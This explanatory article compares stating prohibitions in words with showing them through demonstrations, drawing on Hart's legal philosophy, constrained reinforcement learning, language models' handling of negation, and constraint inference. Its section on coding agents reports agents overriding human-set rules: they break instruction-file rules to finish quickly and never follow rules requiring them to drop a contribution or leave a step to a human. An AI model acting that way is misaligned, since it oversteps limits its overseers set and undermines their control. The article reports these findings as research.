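# Stating prohibitions in language versus showing them through demonstrations

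## What it means to state a prohibition or to show one

A prohibition is a rule that some act or outcome is not to occur, whatever the task. An agent, such as a child, a new employee or a household robot, learns one mainly by being told it in words or by working it out from how an expert behaves. Lawyers are used to both methods, since they work with statutes, which state rules, and precedents, which only show them. In machine learning, researchers train software agents to stay out of forbidden states using either written sentences or recordings of experts. Few experiments teach the same prohibitions both ways, and most of the evidence on how the methods compare comes from studies of concept teaching, work on learning rewards, or tests of one method alone. The basic contrast comes from legal philosophy, where it rests on argument and court cases rather than experiments.

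### Two fathers on the way to church

In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*, H.L.A. Hart (1961) observes that a large society cannot give each person separate directions for each occasion, so it has to pass on general standards in advance. Legislation does this with many general classifying words, while precedent uses very few. Hart illustrates the difference with two fathers. One tells his son before church that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat as he goes in and tells his son to watch.

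The boy who has only the example to go on must work out whether to use the same hand, whether to do it slowly, and whether the hat has to go under the seat. Hart points out that such doubts arise even when the father is clear about the answers. The father may know that the hand is irrelevant, but his example does not convey this because it shows the relevant and irrelevant features together. The boy still manages to attend to the hat and ignore the hand because he knows roughly what adults care about and what sort of occasion church is. An example teaches with the help of much that the learner already knows, and a machine may know none of it.

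The boy who heard the rule seems to have no such trouble, because the words "man", "hat" and "church" identify the features that matter. He only has to recognise a church when he enters one and draw the conclusion, which he can do on his own without guessing what his father would approve of.

Hart then retracts about half of this. Suppose a rule forbids vehicles in the park. A motor-car is clearly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share some features with it and lack others, and the word does not settle whether the shared ones are enough. Canons of interpretation help only up to a point, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting. In borderline cases, Hart argues, the word does little more than mark out the plain case as an example. Anyone deciding about roller skates must ask whether they resemble a car closely enough in the respects that matter,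 which is the kind of question the boy was asking about his father's left hand. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture, a term that Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, traces to a 1945 paper by Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle.

Real courts face this problem too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses Garner v Burr, an English case of 1951. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was, because Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces, among other things, and iron wheels damage them whatever they carry. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" means in English, but they disagreed about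 what it covered in that rule. If the rule had been a tax on vehicles, the right answer about the coop might have been different.

Hart thought better drafting could not cure this, because legislators do not know every combination of facts the future will bring and so have not decided what they want in each. Those who keep cars out of the park have chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they have not yet chosen between quiet and a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody had thought of the toy car. Legislators can fix the meaning of "vehicle" in advance and have it applied mechanically, but the rule then catches cases they would have wanted to let through.

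How much this matters depends on the prohibition. Hart gives the rule against killing as an example of one that works well in words. Very few circumstances change how people judge a killing, so the exceptions, such as self-defence, can be listed. Carelessness is harder to define in advance because it depends more on the circumstances. Stopping, looking and listening before crossing traffic is usually good practice, but it may be worse than useless when the driver is taking a bleeding passenger to hospital. The law therefore sets a standard of reasonable care, and courts decide case by case what it requires.

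Frederick Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* recounts the 1958 debate in which Lon Fuller insisted that the language of a rule never settles a legal outcome by itself, even in what Hart took to be the clear core. If Fuller is right, a learner needs some grasp of a rule's purpose even to apply it to the motor-car. That narrows the advantage of words but hardly removes it, since someone who learns from an example must guess both the purpose and which features of the example serve it.

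Examples can convey rules more clearly than Hart's church example suggests. In most cases there is little doubt about what a precedent stands for, and English courts have used precedent to build a great many rules as determinate as any statute. Hart concedes, however, that there is no single method for extracting the rule from a precedent, and that later courts can narrow the rule by finding a relevant difference or widen it by dropping a restriction. The difference between words and examples is therefore one of degree. Both work in ordinary cases and both leave some cases unsettled, but words restrict which features matter more tightly, and more permanently, than an example does.

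### Why prohibitions are a special case

Hart's hat rule is a command, which suits demonstration because a father can visibly take off his hat. Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in the chapter *The Analysis of Norms* of *Norm and Action*, distinguishes commands, permissions and prohibitions by whether something ought to be done, may be done or must not be done. Commands and prohibitions can be defined in terms of each other, so "take off your hat" and "do not leave your hat on" mean much the same. They differ far more when the learner has to work from a demonstration, meaning a recorded course of behaviour by an expert whom the learner takes to respect the rule. A demonstration shows what the expert did, so a prohibition appears in it only as something the expert did not do.

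One of the questions Hart gives the boy is whether it matters that his father does not put his hat back on inside the church. Presumably it does, and that part of the rule is a prohibition. But the father also does not whistle, eat a sandwich, or move to another pew halfway through. There are countless things he does not do during that hour, and hardly any of them have to do with a rule.

Von Wright's account of forbearance helps cut the list down. In his chapter *Act and Ability*, to forbear from an act is to be able to do it on that occasion and leave it undone. Nobody can forbear to close a window that is already shut, or to change the weather. In stronger senses of the word, the agent also knows he can do the act and chooses not to, and in the strongest sense he feels tempted to do it. The stronger the sense in which an omission is a forbearance, the better evidence it is of a rule. If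 the father leaves his hat on his knee even though the church is freezing, the boy has better evidence that a rule forbids wearing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that silence can convey a command only when something in the circumstances distinguishes it from plain inaction.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents an algorithm based on much the same idea. The algorithm starts from a safe demonstration that is at or near the best the expert could do. It then searches for other ways of completing the task that would have further reduced whatever the expert was trying to minimise, keeping to what the learner already knows about how the machine moves and where it must start and finish. The expert could have chosen any of these alternatives and had a reason to, so each must break some constraint that the learner does not yet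 know about. If the learner did not know what the expert was trying to minimise, it could not tell whether the expert avoided an action because it was prohibited or simply had no reason to take it.

A prohibition can sometimes be shown by recording the forbidden act and labelling it as wrong, but if the act is a collision or breaks crockery, recording it causes the damage that the rule was meant to prevent. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object to methods that need data from agents that may break the constraint, because such data can be difficult or unsafe to collect on real machines. Their learner sees only compliant behaviour, and uses a learned model of the environment to generate the higher-reward behaviour that the expert did not carry out.

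Demonstrations show permissions more directly than prohibitions. If the expert respects the rule, the learner can see that whatever the expert does is allowed. A sentence like "Smoking prohibited" names the forbidden activity but leaves people to infer what else they may do in the room. Von Wright reads it as ordering people who are smoking to stop and forbidding everyone else to start, and it applies equally to people who have never wanted a cigarette.

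### The constrained decision problem

Researchers who work on machines need to define these ideas more exactly, and they usually start with the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a set of states (for a robot, where it is and what it is holding) and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state and a reward, a number measuring how well that step served the task. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each available action. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

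To add a prohibition, researchers add a constraint, which is a set of states or actions the agent must avoid or a limit on a cost. The cost comes from a cost function, which assigns a penalty to states or actions that break the constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out the resulting problem, which in its simplest form is

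$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \varepsilon .$$

Here π is the policy, r the reward and c the cost for taking action a in state s at step t. The factor γ, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the limit ε.

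If ε equals the lowest possible cost, usually zero, the constraint is hard and the agent must never incur the cost. If ε is larger, the constraint is soft, and the agent may occasionally enter a strongly forbidden state as long as the average cost stays low enough. Zhang and colleagues write the hard version as a condition that must hold at every step with probability 1. An everyday prohibition sounds hard, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) limits violations only on average and leaves zero violations to later work. An agent that "satisfies the constraint" in a paper of this kind may therefore still violate it occasionally.

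Subtracting a large penalty from the reward would be simpler, because it leaves one quantity to maximise, but Yang and colleagues warn that large penalties can destabilise training and produce an agent that refuses to move. Chou and colleagues add that a self-driving car must avoid collisions outright, whereas a penalty would only discourage them. They also note that once the penalty is part of the reward, someone learning from an expert's behaviour cannot tell whether the expert swerved to avoid the penalty or because the other way was better anyway.

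Stating and showing are two ways of supplying the missing cost function c. When someone states the prohibition, the text determines c and sometimes the limit as well. In one sentence from Yang and colleagues' experiments, the agent has special shoes for walking on lava but can use them only five times. Another forbids visiting lava before water. The equivalent formula counts every step on which the agent is in lava without having been in water earlier, and requires the count to be zero. Almost anyone can write the sentence without the training needed to write the formula. But the agent still has to link "lava" and "water" to things in its surroundings, which is called grounding.

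Learning c from behaviour is related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an expert's behaviour what reward the expert was pursuing. Constraint inference, also called inverse constraint learning, usually treats the reward as known and infers which constraint would explain why the expert did not collect more of it.

The case for showing a prohibition is strongest when the expert cannot put the rule into words. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car merging on a highway. The safe gap to the next vehicle is smaller in slow, dense traffic and good weather, and larger in fast traffic and bad weather. A practised driver keeps the right distance without being able to write down the function that determines it.

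### From the door to the sink

Most of these difficulties arise in a simple hypothetical case where a robot has to get from the kitchen door to the sink by one of three routes.

| Route | Travel cost | What the robot meets |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | crosses a rug and passes a lamp |
| Detour | 6 | crosses a mat |
| Long way round | 8 | no rug, lamp or mat |

The expert always takes the detour. The travel costs represent time and effort, so a route with travel cost 4 earns a reward of −4. This is the nominal reward, the task reward the learner assumes the expert is pursuing, leaving aside the unknown constraint. The travel costs are separate from the cost function c, which would penalize the robot for breaking a prohibition.

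Suppose the owner tells the robot to keep off the rug. The robot now knows that the lamp doesn't matter, but it still has to find the rug and decide whether a mat counts as one, much as someone applying a ban on vehicles has to decide whether roller skates count. If it decides that the mat counts, it will take a longer route to avoid it, and the owner may not understand why.

If the owner says nothing and the robot only watches the expert, it can infer that the mat is allowed, because the expert walks across it every time. The expert also keeps passing up a shorter route, so something on that route is presumably off limits. But the rug and the lamp are both on it, and watching another dozen trips along the detour won't help the robot tell which is prohibited. The expert never takes an even longer route either, but the robot learns nothing about prohibitions from this, since the expert would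 avoid the extra distance anyway. The robot can use a likelihood calculation to decide how much confidence to place in each candidate prohibition.

Stating a prohibition and showing one can differ in four ways. The first is the amount of teaching required, which for a stated prohibition includes the training that taught the robot what "rug" means, and for a shown one includes the recordings. The second is how well the prohibition transfers, for example to a kitchen where the lamp is on the other side of the room. The third is the kind of error each method invites. A robot told to keep off the rug may misjudge whether a mat counts, while a robot shown the detour may conclude that it should avoid the lamp. The fourth is whether anyone notices the error. In the original kitchen, a robot that wrongly avoids the lamp still takes the detour its owner wants, so nobody there has a reason to correct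 it.

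## How an agent gets a prohibition from a sentence

When the owner tells the kitchen robot to keep off the rug, the robot has to read the sentence as a ban, find the rug with its camera, turn the ban into a cost function or a map of forbidden places, and choose a route to the sink that respects it. It can go wrong at any of these steps, and the mistakes look alike to an observer. A robot that misreads the sentence and a robot that mistakes the rug for floorboards both end up standing on the rug. Nearly all the experiments on these steps test only stated prohibitions, so they show how well an agent can follow a sentence, but not whether a demonstration would have worked better.

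### HazardWorld and POLCO

Yang and colleagues built HazardWorld, to their knowledge the first benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents that must obey written constraints, and trained an agent called POLCO on it. POLCO is now dated because it processed sentences with a small network instead of a large pre-trained language model, but later researchers kept the grid task and tried to fix POLCO's weaknesses.

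In the grid version, the agent moves around a 13 by 13 board and sees only the 7 by 7 squares around it. It collects a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The board also has patches of lava, water and grass, which are harmless unless a sentence given at the start of the episode restricts them. A budgetary constraint limits how often the agent may enter a kind of square, as in "You can get in lava, but only once". A relational constraint sets a minimum distance, as in "Always stay 1 step away from lava". A sequential constraint forbids one kind of square after the agent has touched another, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass". In a second version, the agent steers a simulated robot towards a goal among puddles, vases, pillars and moving cubes, and receives distance readings instead of a picture of the board.

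The researchers wanted sentences that sounded natural, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write them. Each worker saw a picture of the board and a note such as "Dangerous Block: lava, Number of Times: 5", and had to tell a friend what she could or could not do. An undergraduate then removed entries that were off topic or unclear about what to avoid. This left 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. The dataset cost about $1,500.

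One of POLCO's two parts, the constraint interpreter, combines the sentence with the agent's view of the board to produce a mask, a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones in which the ones mark the squares the sentence is about, such as every visible patch of lava. It also predicts a threshold from the sentence, the number of times the agent may enter those squares. In the constrained decision problem, the mask supplies the cost c and the threshold supplies the limit ε. For sequential constraints, the interpreter also keeps a memory of where the agent has been. Under the rule about grass and water, the mask stays empty until the agent steps on grass and then marks the water.

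The policy network, which chooses the moves, receives the view of the board, the mask, the threshold and a running count of how far the agent has gone over its budget, but not the sentence itself. This separation lets the researchers change the task without teaching the agent the words again. They can also impose two constraints at once by adding their masks together.

The researchers trained the interpreter first, using about 5,000 episodes in which an agent moved around the boards at random, walking into lava and water. For each sentence, they had a cost function in code that defined exactly what the sentence forbade, which gave them the correct mask and threshold for the interpreter to reproduce. They then trained the policy network, using the interpreter's predicted penalties in place of the true ones. Training both together would have optimised the policy against masks that were still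 wrong.

Before POLCO could obey a sentence, somebody had to write code defining what hundreds of similar sentences meant, and an agent had to break those rules many times while the code recorded the violations. After that, nobody has to write code for a new sentence.

To test this, Yang and colleagues held back 197 of the grid sentences and paired them with 5,000 new boards. They also changed the value of the key from 3 points to −3, so an agent that kept collecting everything would lose points. The policy network could practise the new task, but it got no true penalties, and the interpreter stayed fixed. The underlying constraints were the same as in training, so the test shows whether an agent can understand a new phrasing of a familiar rule, which is easier than understanding a new rule.

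The main baseline was a single network that chose an action directly from the board and the sentence. Across the two versions of HazardWorld, POLCO earned up to 11 times the reward of the baselines and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. On the robot tasks, it outperformed them in most settings. Yang and colleagues say the absolute scores leave a lot of room for improvement.

They also ran an ablation, removing parts of the policy network's input one at a time. They used the true masks and thresholds so that the interpreter's mistakes would not affect the results. The full version averaged 5.12% more reward and 2.22% fewer violations. Removing the mask raised violations by 66.67%, though from a level close to zero. This shows that a correct mask is useful, but it does not measure how often the interpreter produces one, which matters more to someone who wants to rely on prohibitions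 stated in words.

### Costs without labelled violations

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes hand-written cost functions from training. The idea is that a pre-trained language model already encodes the meaning of words like "lava", so it can detect violations without training on labelled examples of them.

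Their method turns the problem into a comparison of two sentences. GPT-3.5 first rewrites the constraint in a shorter and clearer form. A separate program describes in words what the agent has just seen and done. A second language model, of a type called BERT, then converts both sentences into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The predicted cost is

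$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c,h_o)>T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where h_c is the vector for the constraint, h_o is the vector for the description, and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. The researchers set the threshold T at 0.4 for the grid and 0.55 for a robot task.

This test is rather crude. "Do not step on lava" resembles "the agent stepped on lava" because both are about stepping on lava, and "feel free to step on lava" would presumably resemble it too. The method can still work because every sentence it receives is a prohibition, so it never has to distinguish prohibitions from permissions.

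Lou and colleagues improved the second model by training it on pairs of constraints, labeled by whether they forbade the same thing. The share of violations it caught rose from 86.6% to 98.0%, and its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, rose from 87.0% to 93.7%. They then tested the agent on a board covered in lava except for one winding path. The agent broke its constraint an average of 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 times without GPT-3.5's rewriting. They also tried asking a language model directly whether the agent had broken the rule. GPT-3.5 did worst, and GPT-4 did better but still worse than the sentence comparison. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking may well be different now.

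On some tasks the agent broke fewer rules than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that the predictor wrongly classified some risky but permitted moves as violations. If so, the agent had learned a broader prohibition than was intended, which would look like an improvement if only violations were counted.

The program that describes the agent's situation also still required some manual work. It uses templates, so someone had to decide in advance which events to describe. If no template mentions scratches on the floor, the predictor can't detect that the agent is scratching it.

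Comparing one moment with one sentence also fails for a rule like "do not touch lava after you touch grass", where the violation depends on what happened earlier. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore compare the sentence with the whole trajectory, the record of everything the agent has seen and done so far. They wrote more than 200 constraints, some of which require arithmetic. In one, the agent has 20 health points, loses 3 for stepping on lava and 2 for stepping on grass, and must not die. No single square is off limits, but the agent breaks the rule once its losses reach 20 points.

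To get training data, they let an agent move at random and had a template-based program write sentences describing the rules each trajectory had broken. They then trained one network to turn trajectories into vectors and another to do the same for sentences, so that a trajectory's vector was close to those of the rules it broke and far from the others. They also trained the trajectory's vector to resemble the rule's at the step where the violation happens and not before. The resulting detector caught 98% of violations, but about a fifth of its alarms were false.

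Knowing that the agent broke a rule at step 90 does not tell it which earlier move was the mistake. Dong and colleagues deal with this by spreading blame over the steps that came before. One small network predicts a total cost for the episode from the sentence. Another gives each earlier step a share, based partly on how closely the trajectory up to that point resembles the violation. Training pushes the two towards agreement,

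$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t\;\approx\;\hat C(y),$$

where y is the sentence, T is the step at which the agent breaks the rule, ĉ_t is the blame for step t and Ĉ(y) is the predicted total. Nothing outside the two networks fixes how large the total should be. In the example with health points, the blame nevertheless came out higher for lava than for grass, and it grew as the points ran down.

Dong and colleagues then trained agents with three standard algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent broke its constraint.

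| Task and algorithm | True cost | Predicted cost, no blame for earlier steps | Predicted cost with blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61 | 56 | 28 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40 | 52 | 28 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58 | 43 | 48 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26 | 35 | 19 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 35 | 29 | 11 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41 | 23 | 10 |

The predicted cost could work better than the true one because the true cost arrived only at the moment of violation, which also ended the episode, while the predicted cost gave the agent a signal beforehand. A hand-written cost function that also gave early signals might have done just as well. Assigning blame helped in every row except FOCOPS on the grid, where the agent without it also earned only about half the reward. Even the best grid agents broke their constraint in more than a quarter of episodes.

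### Writing the rule in a form people can check

A robot can use a vector, but its owner cannot tell from the vector whether the robot has understood the sentence. Another approach is to translate the sentence into an intermediate form that people can read before the robot acts on it.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn each instruction to a navigating robot into a record with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" fills in the object and the buffer, while "Move slowly near the sofa" fills in the object and a speed. GPT-4o has to convert vaguer cautions into one of these two kinds. One test sentence, "Fruits can fall from the trees", contains no ban, so the system had to infer that the robot should watch where it went near trees.

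The next step is grounding, which here means finding the sofa. Feng and colleagues use one vision model that can find almost any object by name, but because it outlines objects badly, they add a second that draws good outlines but can't identify what it has outlined. The system keeps the well-outlined regions that overlap enough with the named ones. It then uses a depth camera to locate them in three dimensions, stores them so the robot still has them after turning away, and flattens them onto a floor map.

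From this map the system computes the failure set, the states in which the prohibited thing has already happened:

$$\mathcal F=\{x : l(x)-b\le 0\}.$$

Here x is the robot's state and b is the buffer. For a forbidden place, l(x) is the distance to the object. For a speed limit, it is the limit minus the robot's current speed.

A separate program, the safety filter, checks every command from the robot's ordinary route planner before the robot carries it out. It simulates 50 possible sequences of movements over the next few moments, scores each by how close it comes to the failure set at its worst point, and searches again around the best one. The robot carries out the planner's command if it keeps a large enough margin from the failure set, and otherwise follows the safest sequence the filter has found. A smoother version of the filter looks for the safe command closest to the planner's.

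Many earlier filters compute in advance the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a given machine is no longer certain to avoid the failure set. A car going too fast to stop before a wall is in the tube even though it has not hit anything yet. Feng and colleagues skip this computation, and so give up any formal guarantee, because they want the owner to be able to add a new rule at any moment.

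GPT-4o translated the instruction into the right record in 52 of 60 tests. In the other eight it asked the user for clarification, which is about the best way for such a system to fail. In simulation, the robot obeyed the rule in every run for forbidden places, minimum distances and vague cautions, and in 93% of runs for speed limits. A version that only avoided collisions never obeyed minimum distances. With vague cautions, however, the robot both obeyed the rule and reached its goal in only 60% of runs. In the rest it ran out of time, because the forbidden region had grown too large or the filter kept overruling the planner. The simulations used perfect sensing and five runs per instruction, and the results for vague cautions come from only ten runs. In a cluttered office, a real robot using the system obeyed "Don't go under the standing desk", while the collision-only version tried to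 take the short cut underneath.

The template limits what anyone can tell the robot. It has no field for the order of events, so HazardWorld's rule against visiting lava before water does not fit. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express it. The logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". G means "always from now on", and p W q means that p stays true until q happens, or for ever if q never happens. Two of HazardWorld's sequential rules then become

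$$\neg\text{lava}\;\,W\;\,\text{water}\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(\text{grass}\rightarrow G\,\neg\text{water}).$$

The formula on the left forbids lava until the agent has been in water. The one on the right permanently forbids water once the agent has stepped on grass. A formula can also set a budget of visits, but this is clumsy because each permitted visit needs another layer.

A standard procedure converts such a formula into a small machine that tracks the agent. For the rule about lava and water, the machine needs only two settings as long as the agent has kept the rule: "no water yet" and "water visited". It switches to the second when the agent enters water. While the setting is "no water yet", every move into lava is forbidden. If the agent's state includes the current setting, a rule about the past becomes an ordinary ban on certain states, and the usual methods for constrained problems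 apply.

Translating the English into the formula is the difficult part, because the machine will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Somebody also has to define when "lava" counts as true. Yang and colleagues mention a parser that Christopher Wang and others trained to turn English into temporal logic for robots, but they group it with work in which sentences describe how the agent should carry out a task rather than what it must avoid.

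Programmers now face the same problem with coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. Projects give these agents rules in an instruction file. The file for Microsoft's VS Code editor, for example, forbids one command for compiling code. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that turns such files into checks a computer can run. According to the paper, agents may break a written rule because they overlook it, or because they prioritize following the conventions of the surrounding code or finishing the task quickly.

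*AgentLTL* (2026) tests a checker that compares an agent's actions with rules about order, number and similar matters, then blocks any forbidden action and warns the agent. After a warning about order or number, the agents repeated the same action less than 1.1% of the time. The warnings also led to retries, which added about six actions for one model and ten for another. These figures cover the enforcement of rules already in formal terms and do not measure how well anyone translates a sentence into such a rule. Still, they suggest that language models rarely keep breaking a rule once a warning identifies the specific action that breaks it.

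### How well current models read and obey "not"

The newer systems all depend on a language model to read the prohibition, and many agents act on the sentence directly, without converting it to an intermediate form. In 2026, several groups measured how well this works. The strongest models at the end of that year are newer than any they tested, so the scores apply to models people were using that year, not to the best available.

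An agent first has to read the sentence correctly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any city other than Madrid would be a good answer, but models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The negated question is odd enough to look like a typing mistake, so in some cases a model may have treated it as one and answered the original question.

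The researchers also looked inside four open models and found a weakness that would explain many of the errors. These models handle negation by suppressing the original answer and boosting a favourite alternative, such as Paris. If the original answer is strong enough, the model still gives it, and the models did repeat themselves more when they had been more confident. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly reports near-perfect accuracy for most models on positive prompts and significantly worse accuracy on negated ones, although the models' internal calculations did respond to the negation. This is a problem for prohibitions because a sentence like "keep off the rug" has to name the thing the agent should avoid.

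A good deal of the apparent trouble with negation, however, comes from sentence length and word order. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for answers of an exact length and changed only the wording. Models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly eight words" and similar requests, 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than eight words", and 28.9% with a version beginning with "Avoid". But they complied with "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" as often as with the plain request. Nine of the models also received a purely positive sentence with the number at the end, and their compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7%, nearly as low as with "Avoid".

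Whether an agent follows a rule also depends on what it would do without the rule. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models writing code followed more than 99% of the rules that matched their default behavior, and did much worse on rules that went against it. This affects prohibitions in particular, since people seldom forbid something the agent was not going to do.

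Scores can also mislead because of how researchers count violations. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a rule against using a certain letter. GPT-5.5 failed 58 times, but in 50 of those cases it declined the task as impossible and used the letter while explaining why. Claude 4.7 Opus failed 146 times, 46 of them because it repeated the rule, which contained the letter.

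Models can also become less likely to obey a prohibition as a conversation gets longer. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models rules about formatting. One model's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required reference number. Checking only for the reference number would have missed this decline. Two other models showed the same pattern, and a fourth rarely broke any rules. Repeating the rules restored compliance. Gamage has not tested whether compliance with more serious prohibitions falls at the same rate.

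Sometimes the agent's task conflicts directly with the prohibition. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects with rules about contributions written by AI. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had written the code. No agent ever followed a rule that required it to give up the contribution or leave a step to a human, though the rule about leaving a step to a human had only nine or ten valid runs per agent. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) notes that putting the exact text of the rule in the prompt did not increase refusals. The agents therefore probably understood the rule but gave more weight to the request for a contribution.

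Robots have had the most trouble with stated prohibitions. Many now run on vision-language-action models, single networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested three such models on pairs of instructions for the same scene, one positive and one with an exclusion, such as placing any food except the chips on the plate. The model π0.5, trained only on positive instructions, succeeded on 92.77% of positive instructions and 2.60% of those with exclusions. On a real robot arm, the rates were 91.6% and 12.4%. In a cooking task, it failed all 50 trials with an exclusion.

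This was fairly easy to repair. Li and colleagues paired each exclusion with positive instructions that satisfied it. For example, they paired "any food except the chips" with the instructions for the hamburger and the fries. They then added a few small layers to the model and trained them to process each exclusion the way the model already processed the paired instructions. Success on exclusions rose to 88.45% in simulation and 88.8% on the real arm, with hardly any loss on positive instructions. Training on newly recorded demonstrations of the exclusions worked equally well in simulation but took 180 hours instead of about five. With both methods, the researchers trained the model on exclusions they had chosen beforehand, so the result does not show that the robot would understand a new one.

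*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes tests in which six versions of vision-language-action (VLA) models received empty, meaningless or impossible instructions. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six. Fine-tuning one model to hold still did not reliably keep it still. A check outside the model worked better. It held the robot back if its first planned movements were nearly the same as they would have been with no instruction. With empty and meaningless instructions, this check kept the robot still for five of the six.

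## How an agent infers a prohibition from expert behaviour

When the expert in the kitchen keeps passing up a route with a higher reward, the robot infers that something on that route is probably off limits. All constraint inference relies on this reasoning from the better options an expert rejects. The experiments, nearly all run in simulation, use only demonstrations. They therefore show how well a learner can recover a hidden prohibition from behaviour, but not whether stating it in a sentence would have taught it sooner.

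An agent can use this argument to identify a route that may be prohibited, but not to work out why. Chou and colleagues' algorithm narrows the possible prohibitions to things that the better alternatives involved and the expert's behaviour did not. Scobee and Sastry (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this algorithm has no principled way to rank the remaining candidates. Their method ranks them by how likely each one makes the expert's behaviour.

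### Scoring a candidate prohibition

Scobee and Sastry start from a model of the task that leaves out the unknown constraint, such as a model of cars in general, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road stays within 100 km/h because of a speed limit and within 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. The method infers which constraints are missing from the general model to explain this behaviour. It treats the speed limit and the weak engine alike, since both appear only as speeds or accelerations that never occur. As in von Wright's point about forbearance, the learner needs to know what the car can do before it can tell that only the speed limit is a prohibition.

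The method also needs a model of how experts choose. Scobee and Sastry use the principle of maximum entropy, which here means assuming that the expert prefers higher reward and otherwise assuming as little as possible. If actions have certain outcomes, each trajectory ξ then has the probability

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\xi'}e^{R(\xi')},$$

where R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory and Z is the sum over every trajectory the model allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expert usually takes a good route and occasionally a worse one.

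A hard constraint C removes some trajectories. Their terms drop out of the sum, which shrinks from Z to a smaller number Z_C, and every remaining trajectory becomes more probable. If an expert gives N independent demonstrations D and all of them comply with C, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid \text{no constraint})}=\left(\frac{Z}{Z_C}\right)^{N}.$$

The rewards of the demonstrations are the same with or without the constraint, so they cancel. If any demonstration breaks a candidate constraint C, its probability under C is zero and C is ruled out. The best candidate is therefore the one that removes the most probability without excluding anything the expert did. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidates as equally plausible beforehand, so the one with the highest likelihood is also the most probable.

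In the kitchen, the short route has a weight of e⁻⁴ (about 0.0183), the detour e⁻⁶ (about 0.0025), and the long way round e⁻⁸ (about 0.0003). The table compares some candidate prohibitions after the robot has watched the expert take the detour three times.

| Candidate prohibition | Routes left | Probability of the detour on one trip | Likelihood of three detours, relative to no prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
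| None | all three | 0.117 | 1 |
| The rug | detour, long way | 0.881 | 423 |
| The lamp | detour, long way | 0.881 | 423 |
| The rug and a spot on the long way | detour | 1 | 619 |
| The mat | short route, long way | 0 | 0 |

Without a prohibition, the expert would take the detour about one time in nine. If the short route is forbidden, each detour is about 7.5 times as likely, and three in a row are about 420 times as likely. After seeing three detours in a row, the robot can therefore be fairly sure that something on the short route is off limits.

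That confidence depends on how careful the robot assumes the expert is, because a detour by someone who often wanders is weak evidence of a rule. In the formula, making the expert more careful has the same effect as raising the travel costs. If all three costs were doubled, each detour would multiply the likelihood by 55, and if they were halved, by only 3.

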